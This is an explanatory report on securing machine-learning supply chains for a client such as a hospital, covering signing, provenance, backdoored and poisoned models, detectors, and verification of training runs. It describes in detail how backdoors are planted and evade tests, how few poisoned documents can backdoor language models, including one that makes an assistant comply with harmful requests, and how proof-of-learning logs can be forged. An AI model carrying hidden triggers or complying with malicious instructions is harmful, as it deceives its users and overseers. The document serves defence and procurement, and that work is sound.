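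Five malware scanners raised no alarm, but this is weak evidence of stealth because, as Rahaman and colleagues explain, the scanners' public rules don't yet cover attacks on machine learning runtimes. It matters more for a client's requirements that a signature on the package would have been valid. The extension also has limits. ONNX Runtime gives extensions unusually broad access during training, whereas a plugin for TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference software, can access only the inputs of its own operation. This was also a laboratory demonstration, unlike the theft of LiteLLM's token. The hospital can remove most of the risk by installing only the extension that its chips require, and getting it from the chips' manufacturer. That extension then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

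### From pinned versions to a bill of materials

The easiest control is to pin versions, which means specifying the exact version of every package and model instead of accepting the newest. Hugging Face lets clients pin a model, along with any code in its folder, to a particular revision. Without pinning, a publisher could pass the hospital's review and change the code the following week. But pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so somebody has to review updates on a schedule. Waiting even one day before adopting a new release would have avoided both bad versions of LiteLLM, though a client may want to make exceptions for urgent fixes.

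The hospital then records the hash of every approved file, and its servers refuse any file with a different hash. When it first downloads a file, the hospital should get the expected hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who can replace the file on that page can probably replace the hash too.

A signature also identifies the publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. A model is usually a folder of many files, so the tool lists each file with its hash and signs the list. One signature therefore covers the weights, settings and code. The publisher can sign with its own key or with Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an account such as a work email address and records it in a public log. NVIDIA signs models in its own catalogue, but Hugging Face doesn't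 require signatures, so a client that insists on them will have fewer models to choose from.

A valid signature proves that someone with control of a particular key or account signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the model behaves safely, that the signer made it, or that the version is current. Anyone can sign a copy of someone else's weights, and the signature on an old release with a known flaw remains valid. The requirement should name the signer, because "All models must carry a valid signature" would allow a model signed by anyone, including an attacker.

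Build provenance covers the step before release. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, says a software producer should record the source code, build system and inputs that produced a file with a given hash. At level 1 the producer supplies this record. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it, so the producer's staff can't simply write one by hand. At level 3 the service also isolates each build from the others and from the signing key, which makes a false record much harder to produce. SLSA suits packages and converters well, but the equivalent of a build for a model is the training run, and a record of the script and data doesn't show that the trainer used them.

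A bill of materials lists everything in a product. Two common formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the list for a model should include its parent models, major datasets, any models that generated its training data or scored its answers, licences, and everyone who can still access or update it after deployment. Few companies could fill this in today. Those that download open models rarely record how they alter them, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

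The controls differ in how they would handle the stolen LiteLLM release and a publisher who is dishonest from the start.

| Control | Release published with a stolen token | Dishonest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and hash | Keeps the release out until the client chooses to update | No effect on the version the client approved |
| Signature | Fails if the thief lacks the signing key | Valid |
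| SLSA provenance | Missing, if the thief bypassed the usual build service | Valid, and identifies the source code to review |
| Bill of materials | Shows which systems need cleaning | Depends on the publisher's honesty |

### Country of origin as a stand-in for trust

None of these controls detects a careful, dishonest publisher, so many clients choose publishers they trust, and some use nationality as a guide. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed a rule based on nationality in a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, the report recommends barring Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.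 It also recommends creating a bill of materials for AI, Smalley reports.

The chairs argue that these models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and that they are hard to remove once a company relies on them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one would take six months. The first argument is serious for a security engineer because, if a client can't find a well-hidden backdoor by testing, it has to consider who might have wanted to plant one, and a government can pressure companies in its own jurisdiction.

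CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. That is a good reason to avoid those DeepSeek models for agents. But the result is about particular models, and a client can test for this weakness directly. An American model that did as badly should be avoided for agents too.

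A publisher's nationality does not reliably show where a model's weights came from. NVIDIA is American, but its documentation shows that it built some of its Nemotron models from the weights of Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Others started from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA's own weights. Chang and colleagues, who work at Cisco and the company VAIL, studied whether the origin of the weights can still be detected after NVIDIA's further training.

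The researchers compared models' weights using Cisco's toolkit and their behaviour on fixed inputs using VAIL's. For each Nemotron model, they used the Cisco method to find the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184, then counted how many were Qwen models. On average, Qwen models made up 20.9% of the matches for Nemotron models with Qwen ancestry, 11.9% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights and zero for those built on Llama. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue, so the Qwen descendants had clearly more Qwen matches than expected by chance. VAIL's method put the three groups in the same order.

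These are averages, and a client usually has one model to judge. With the Cisco method, the share of Qwen neighbours ranged from 7% to 33% both among Qwen descendants and among models built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a count of neighbours can't determine a single model's ancestry. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not proof, because two models can also resemble each other through shared training data or design. A client can use such a tool to question a supplier's bill of materials, but still needs documents or the original weights to establish descent.

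A rule based on nationality can also exclude models that pose less risk than their origin suggests. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. The committees accept that running models in the country substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Local hosting does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, however. A requirement should therefore cover the two risks in separate clauses, one on who hosts and can update the model and one on whose weights it descends from.

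The clause on descent must specify how far back it applies. NVIDIA trained its AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a DeepSeek model that was itself built from a Qwen model. If the contract only bars "models from Chinese companies", the hospital and its contractor are left to argue over whether NVIDIA's model is allowed.

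## What a client can learn by testing a model that someone else trained

After checking its base model and code, the hospital sends them to the contractor with its labelled scans. Some weeks later, the contractor returns a new file of weights. The hospital has to run the model to find out whether it works.

The usual acceptance test uses labelled scans that the contractor has never seen. Let F be the architecture, W the returned weights, and D the set of held-back scans x with their correct labels y. Then

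accuracy(W) = (number of scans in D for which F(x; W) = y) ÷ (number of scans in D)

and the hospital accepts the model if accuracy(W) ≥ t, where t is a threshold agreed in advance. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, suggest three sources for t: the client's own requirements, the accuracy of a simpler model that the client trained itself, or the contract.

A single threshold can fail even when the contractor is honest. Suppose the hospital holds back 5,000 scans, of which 200 show a collapsed lung, and sets t at 95%. A model that never flags anything gets 4,800 scans right, scores 96% and passes. The hospital should therefore set separate thresholds for scans with and without a collapsed lung.

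Separate thresholds don't solve backdoors, because an attacker can make the trigger as rare as they like. If one scan in a million happens to contain it, the chance that none of the 5,000 test scans does is (1 − 0.000001)^5,000, or about 99.5%. Even if one did, the extra wrong answer would lower the accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

### Why a backdoored model passes

Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with small image models. Their attacker is the outside trainer, who can change the training data, the labels, the training settings or the weights. But the trainer has to return weights that fit the client's architecture, and never sees the data the client holds back for testing.

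BadNets tested backdoors in models that recognise handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is dark in ordinary images. The experiment covered all 90 ways to have one digit misread as another, with a separate backdoored model for each. On clean images, these models' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without a backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, they gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time.

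Another model, which classified American road signs, mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when they carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained model. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model misclassified a photograph of it.

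A client who set a separate accuracy threshold for each type of sign would probably have rejected one of these models. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, while the average over all clean signs fell by only about three points. But when the trigger was a picture of a flower, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by less than four points and the average rose slightly. An attacker can try several triggers and deliver the model that performs best on clean signs.

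The hospital's threat model also assumes that no backdoor in the base model survives fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues tested this by taking a backdoored model trained on American traffic signs and retraining its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model's accuracy on clean signs was 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for a model retrained from a base model without a backdoor. With the trigger present, the accuracies were 61.6% and 70.2%. When the attacker had amplified the backdoor before releasing the base model, accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. The client in this experiment left the earlier layers unchanged, so the result is weaker evidence about fine-tuning that changes every weight.

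### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, the hospital could not find some backdoors with any test or by studying the weights. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

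Suppose the bank receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient algorithm can determine which model the bank received with noticeably more success than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The weaker version of this definition assumes the bank has query access, meaning it can submit inputs and see the answers, as it would through an API. The stronger version assumes full access, which also lets the bank see the architecture, all the weights and the training data.

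The query-access backdoor works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer trains an honest model and creates a private and a public key. The trainer then adds a small component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and checks the signature with the public key. The component overrides the honest model's output only if the signature is valid, which practically never happens with ordinary inputs. To trigger the backdoor, the trainer signs the message with the private key and writes the signature into the input.

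Nobody can forge a signature without the private key, so the bank can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the honest one differ. Even someone who has seen many triggered applications can't produce a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

This construction does not hide the added component from someone who reads the whole network. A client that chose the architecture and holds the weights might notice it, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network of about four layers, which would add little to a large model. A client that uses the model through an API cannot notice it.

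The full-access backdoor is better hidden, but the proof covers only simple models. One of them is called random Fourier features and has a single hidden layer. The training program draws that layer's weights at random, leaves them as they are, and learns only how to combine the results. The model's decision is the sign (plus or minus) of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

where x is the input, the g's and b's are random, and the w's are learned. The dishonest trainer uses the client's data and runs the agreed algorithm faithfully, but it draws the g's from a doctored source. They look random and contain a hidden pattern, which the secret key exploits. The key is a short list of changes to the input. Adding it to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The whole sum then changes sign too, and "refuse" becomes "approve".

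Telling the doctored numbers from properly generated ones would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A similar backdoor exists for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the simple units used in many neural networks. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables. Both backdoors stay hidden even if the client sees the random numbers that the trainer used. But the Fourier version is easy to copy, because anyone who has both the original and the altered version of an input can subtract one from the other to get the key.

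The hospital's X-ray model has many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them, so the full-access proof does not apply to it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call that construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Their results also don't imply that every backdoor is hard to find, since a careless attacker may leave obvious traces. But the results do mean that a client's contract can't reasonably demand a test that certifies any model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors.

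They also examined two countermeasures that don't require the client to find the backdoor. One is to train the returned model a little more. But a trainer can add one layer to any network so that gradient descent (the standard training method) doesn't change it. A client that compared the weights before and after would notice that nothing had changed, which is a good reason to reject the model. The other countermeasure is to add random noise to each input several times and average the answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and a trainer who knows the noise level can plan for it. A client could also require the trainer to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers the algorithm used.

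### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the same researchers later helped develop a partial remedy. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare it to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that are usually right. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Instead of asking for 7 + 5 directly, a user picks a random number, say 30, and asks for 7 + 30, which is 37, and 5 − 30, which is 75 when only the last two digits count. The user then asks for 37 + 75 and gets 12. An attacker who had corrupted only the answer to 7 + 5 would gain nothing. Each attempt uses three answers, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and the majority result of many attempts is almost certainly right.

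The same approach works for a model if the quantity it predicts is nearly a linear function of the inputs. To get an answer for a suspicious input, the client picks two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. The client queries the model at both points and uses the line through the two answers to estimate the answer for the suspicious input. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the estimates. The client needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on how many measurements each input contains.

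The drawback is that the model must be more precise than the final answer needs to be. With n measurements per input, the basic guarantee requires it to be 20n times as precise on most ordinary inputs, or 2,000 times for 100 measurements.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker, who may control everything about the model, can't control the true answers it is meant to predict. Those answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees. The inputs must follow a known distribution, such as the uniform distribution. The model must also be accurate on average, which the client can check with an ordinary acceptance test.

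Nobody has shown that the relation between the pixels of an X-ray and a collapsed lung is that simple, so the hospital can't use this method for its scans. It might suit a risk score based on a dozen blood measurements, but a hospital could often train a model that small itself. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real models in future.

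### Attackers who supply only data

An annotation company has less power than a trainer because it chooses examples and labels, but not the training settings, random numbers or final weights. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker who works only through labels can't get the kind of protection that a secret signing key gives a dishonest trainer.

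Such an attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and labels the poisoned examples accordingly. If training installs the backdoor, the model has learned the rule from those labels. A defender with as many examples, correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same training and learn the rule too. This attack can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as one that checks for a valid digital signature. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). No backdoor both worked for the attacker and was impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

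The argument applies only if the client has inputs known to set off the backdoor. Kaneko expects these to come from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, or from investigating an incident. A hospital that has never seen the backdoor at work has no such inputs, so the result is more useful for cleaning up after an attack than for deciding whether to accept a delivered model.

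Which of these results applies depends on what the provider does.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the client has | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client can't detect the backdoor by queries | The finished model | Answers to its queries | Any classifier |
| Client can't detect the backdoor even from the weights | The random numbers used in training | Weights, training data and random numbers | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
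| Client can get safe answers without detection | The whole model, but not the true answers | Answers to its queries and, for some methods, labelled data | Simple true relations and known input distributions |
| Client can reconstruct the trigger rule | Only the labels of poisoned examples | Weights and examples marked as triggers or not | Any model that learned its backdoor from labels |

A data supplier may need very few examples to plant a backdoor. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training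 text.

A similar pattern appeared in fine-tuning experiments, where the backdoor made an assistant comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. A contract that allows 1% of examples to be faulty would permit 10 bad examples in a set of 1,000 and 1,000 in a set of 100,000. If an attack's success depends more on the number of bad examples than on their share, the same clause makes an attack easier in the larger set.

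Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. But other work suggests that image models can also be backdoored with little poisoned data. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can add images to the training set but can't control the training process. Poisoning at most 0.01% of the images, or five scans in a training set of 50,000, was enough for the attack to succeed at least 90% of the time. The original BadNets attack needed 7% in the same comparison.

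*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack in which the percentage of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones.

Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise, even though none of the lists contained a German word.

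They suggest that the poisoned lists always combine the same task with the same name, so training on them alone doesn't teach the model to connect German with the name, and that the ordinary lists provide the missing contrast. Clarke and colleagues also found this effect in a small image classifier. They trained it on 500 digits that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". It then classified other digits with the patch as sevens 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

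A client that tests each delivery of data separately can miss a backdoor that appears only when a model is trained on the combined data. For example, the hospital group that wants a summariser might train a small model on the annotation company's examples and find nothing wrong, but mixing them with examples by its own staff could then create a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues used small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data in task and format, as the staff's examples would. The group should therefore test the model that it trains on the final mixture, even if every part has passed a trial.

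The group also cannot rely on screening the text. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model behave badly.

### How well current detectors work

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had other models to compare them with, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. It needs much more computing, but it was arguably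 the most successful approach in the programme's contests.

Methods that worked on images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

Detectors for language models have since had some success, mostly on small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a weight analysis that flagged every backdoored model in its tests. But it also flagged two of six clean models when the training used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A correction removed these false alarms, though for one family of models the alarm threshold is still based on a single clean model. A hospital would find it hard to set such a threshold because it may not know its contractor's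 settings and is unlikely to have clean models trained in the same way.

Other detectors look for the trigger itself. *ToxScreen* (2026) tried candidate words and ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests. Many other words also produced the bad behaviour, and when any word from a certain category could act as the trigger, the method could identify only the category.

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, makes the model generate text, which may repeat poisoned examples the model has memorised. In one test, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this kind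 of sampling on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

A client can also monitor a model's internal signals while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in controlled experiments, such monitors separated backdoored from normal behaviour with a score above 99%, where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. The monitors may fail if the attacker trained the backdoor to avoid a known monitor, and a client that uses the model through an API can't install one.

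Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 20 clean ones and probably the backdoored one. The client should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and its contract should specify who pays for the investigation.

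Removing a backdoor after an alarm is even harder. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a method that cut the success rate of several kinds of trigger from 95–99% to under 1%. The researchers had planted the triggers themselves, so they could check whether the triggers still worked, but a client that doesn't know the trigger can't do this. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the backdoor may remain.

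### What the hospital should still test

An honest contractor can mix up labels, stop training too early or use the wrong file, and an ordinary test can catch all three. The test's precision depends on the number of scans. If a model gets 95% of 5,000 scans right, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. If it finds 95% of the 200 collapsed lungs, the margin is about 3 points. A hospital that cares about the difference between 95% and 93% on collapsed lungs needs to hold back more of those scans for testing.

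Tests can also reveal shortcuts that a model has learned by accident. Reese and colleagues found that such shortcuts can work much like planted backdoors, and gave the example of a model that associates cows with grass. An X-ray model meant to detect collapsed lungs might instead learn to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. It would then do well on an ordinary test set but miss untreated patients, who need the radiologist most urgently. The hospital can check for this by measuring accuracy separately on scans without a drain. It can do the same for each type of scanner, and for scans with stickers, text or bright marks in the corners. These checks would also catch a backdoor as easy to find as the one in the digit experiment.

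The contractor must not get the held-back scans, even after a failed test, because it could train the next version on them. The hospital can describe the errors instead. The acceptance clause should state the thresholds and the kinds of scan they apply to. The hospital still has to trust that the weights contain no backdoor, so that assumption stays in the threat model.

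## Checking that training was carried out as ordered

Tests on the finished X-ray model could not rule out a backdoor, so the hospital may ask its contractor for evidence of how it trained the model. Training suits this kind of check because it consists of many small steps. In each step, the program measures the model's error on a small batch of scans and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Anyone with the same starting weights, batch and settings can repeat the step and compare the results.

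Suppose the contractor trains on 50,000 scans in batches of 50 and goes through the whole set ten times, which makes 10,000 steps. If the run takes a few hours on one GPU, the hospital should probably repeat every step, because no partial check covers as much. Training a large language model can be too expensive to do twice. In that case, the client has to choose which steps to repeat, and the trainer has to record enough to make that possible.

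### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the trainer keep a log. At regular intervals, the trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights. For every step, it also records which examples it used, a signature of those examples and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

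The verifier first examines the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to check whether they fit the stated distribution. If training began from a base model, that model needs its own training log, and so on back to a random start. A hospital that downloads its base model will rarely get such a log. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and reruns the segments with the largest moves in each pass through the data. A segment passes if the rerun ends within a set distance, δ, of the logged weights.

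The main burden on the trainer is storage. A model with 25 million weights of 4 bytes each takes up 100 megabytes, so 100 checkpoints need 10 gigabytes. For a model with 7 billion weights of 2 bytes each, 100 checkpoints need 1.4 terabytes. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that an exact rerun requires storing more than the weights. The training program also keeps running averages of past adjustments, its position in the data and the state of its random number generator, and a rerun from a checkpoint without these can produce a different result.

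Jia and colleagues wanted to help companies prove that a stolen model was theirs, and to check workers who share the training, so they defined a forgery as a log that takes less work to produce than honest training. A contractor who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to do more work than honest training requires, and the definition would not count the resulting log as a forgery.

### How to forge a log

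Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021) described ways to forge a log with much less computation than training requires. In the more practical version, the forger already has the final weights and invents a training history for them. The forger places false checkpoints less than δ apart on a line that leads to the final weights, then alters the training data so that training on them hardly moves the weights. When the verifier reruns a segment, the result stays near the first checkpoint and is therefore also within δ of the second.

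Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack worked only with loose settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%. A verifier could block it by requiring more frequent checkpoints. But they also devised attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation.

One weakness was the tolerance, δ. The verifier has to set it high enough to accept honest reruns, which never match the log exactly, and a forger can use that slack to steer the weights in a different direction. The other was the choice of segments. A forger who knows that the verifier reruns only the largest updates can supply enough large, genuine updates and hide the false ones among the smaller ones.

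Fang and colleagues found that a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update stopped every attack known at the time. They could not prove that it would stop future attacks, and concluded that a provably robust version would require a better theory of how training behaves. For the hospital, the danger is that a contractor trains a backdoored model in private and submits an invented log of an honest run.

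### Why two honest runs differ

The verifier needs a tolerance because computers round their results, and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

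A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of processing units and combines the parts in an order that depends on the chip, so different chips can give different results. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes. For example, some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice, and some treat numbers very close to zero as zero. Most machine learning software has a "deterministic mode", but this only ensures that the same machine running the same software repeats its results.

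The client can check training with the least overhead by rerunning steps on the same type of chip with the same software. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7–14 billion parameters and got bit-for-bit identical results.

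If the trainer and auditor use different chips, the trainer has to do more to make their results match. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate with extra precision and round the intermediate results. This removes most differences, since 2.3401 and 2.3399 both round to 2.34. But 2.3451 and 2.3449 round to different numbers, so the trainer records which way it rounded such borderline values and the auditor rounds them the same way. Training gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with models of 23 million and 117 million parameters.

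The company Gensyn took another approach with RepOps, a library that performs every sum in the same order on every chip. In tests for *Verde* (2025), this slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, but a whole training run was much slower. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They published the data, the code, a hash of every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so that anyone can rerun any step on an ordinary computer.

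They report that training takes about five times as long as with optimised standard software, not counting the time spent hashing every step. With hashing, their figures for the full cluster imply that training was nearly seven times slower.

A client that can demand an exact match no longer needs the tolerance δ, so a forger can't exploit it. If the client allows a tolerance, an honest step can still fail, as *OVIG* (2026) acknowledges, so the contract should specify what happens then. If one honest step in 1,000 fails by chance, a client that checks 300 steps has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

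### The arithmetic of spot checks

To keep the trainer from steering the selection, the client should choose steps at random, once the trainer can no longer change its record. In ReplayAudit, the trainer hashes a record of each step, links the hashes in a chain and gives the client a seal that fixes them all. The client draws the steps only after receiving the seal. For each one, it loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and reruns the training up to that step.

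If a fraction f of the steps is dishonest, a single random check misses them with probability 1 − f. The chance that k checks catch at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, however long the run is. With f = one in a million, the same 300 checks have only a 0.03% chance of success, and the client would need about three million checks to reach 95%. (The formula assumes that the client may draw the same step twice. Without repeats, the chance is slightly higher.)

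Experiments roughly agree with the formula. *SciCheck* (2026) tested fabricated runs with ten random checks each. When 10% of a run was false, up to 35% of such runs should pass under the formula, and 31–49% did. When half of a run was false, none passed. The researchers traced 22 of the passes, and in 21 of them the random checks had missed every false segment.

Under the formula, a contractor who cheats rarely is less likely to be caught, and one dishonest step may be enough. The contractor could swap in tampered weights at a single step and train correctly from there. Every later step would pass the check, because it would be a correct calculation from the tampered weights. If the client has time to recompute 2% of a long run, its chance of catching that step is about 2%.

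Poisoning the training data also requires tampering with only a few steps. Suppose the contractor adds 250 poisoned examples, which was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, one per step in a run of 100,000 steps. Then f is 0.25%, and 300 checks have a 53% chance of catching at least one of the altered steps.

A sudden swap may leave traces, such as an unusually large change in the weights. ReplayAudit draws some of its checks from the steps with the most unusual records and the rest from the whole run. In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped steps. Compared with purely random checks at the same target for catching a bad step, this method cut audit time on a smaller model by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but took 38% longer for skipped steps. A client won't know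 in advance which kind of cheating to expect, and the trainer writes the records that determine which steps look unusual.

The hospital should always check that training began from the approved base model and that the final hash in the sealed record matches the file it received. The first check stops the contractor from starting with different weights, and the second stops it from altering the weights after the last step.

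*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that spot checks deter cheating better than the formula suggests, because a provider caught once loses its client's trust for good. This is plausible for a provider that depends on repeat business, but less so for an intruder who has taken over the provider's machines, since the provider would bear the blame.

### Letting someone else do the rechecking

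The client can also pay two or more providers to train the same model. Under *Verde*, the providers compare hashes of their checkpoints, and if the hashes differ, a referee settles the dispute without repeating the whole run. The result is correct as long as one provider is honest. The total cost at least doubles, and the client has to show its data to every provider, which would be hard to justify for patients' scans.

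Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved most of the checking to the trainer's machine. A program there takes a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, signs it and reruns about 1% of the steps. The fingerprint taken after one step has to match the one taken before the next step, so the trainer can't swap the weights in between without being detected. With a 2-billion-parameter model, this slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. The client only has to check the resulting certificate.

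However, this practical version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate the program. A hospital that has marked its contractor as malicious would rely on that assumption for every result. Secure hardware could protect the checking program instead, although the client would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

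### Evidence about the training data

A contractor may run every step correctly but train on different data from what it reports. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for a procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. They wanted it to withstand any attacker with realistic computing power, including one willing to use more of it than honest training requires.

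One test uses the fact that a model predicts a piece of text unusually well shortly after training on it, an effect that then fades. The verifier takes a few examples that the trainer claims to have used between two checkpoints and measures the model's error on them at each checkpoint. If the error doesn't fall relative to the error on unseen text, the trainer probably skipped those examples. The verifier can test every segment of training between checkpoints this way without rerunning it.

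Choi and colleagues also require the trainer to fix the random seed (the number from which the program derives its random choices) and the order of the data. Otherwise, a forger could search for starting weights or an order of examples that produces the model they want. The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computing needed for the original run, though strong evidence sometimes also requires rerunning a few segments.

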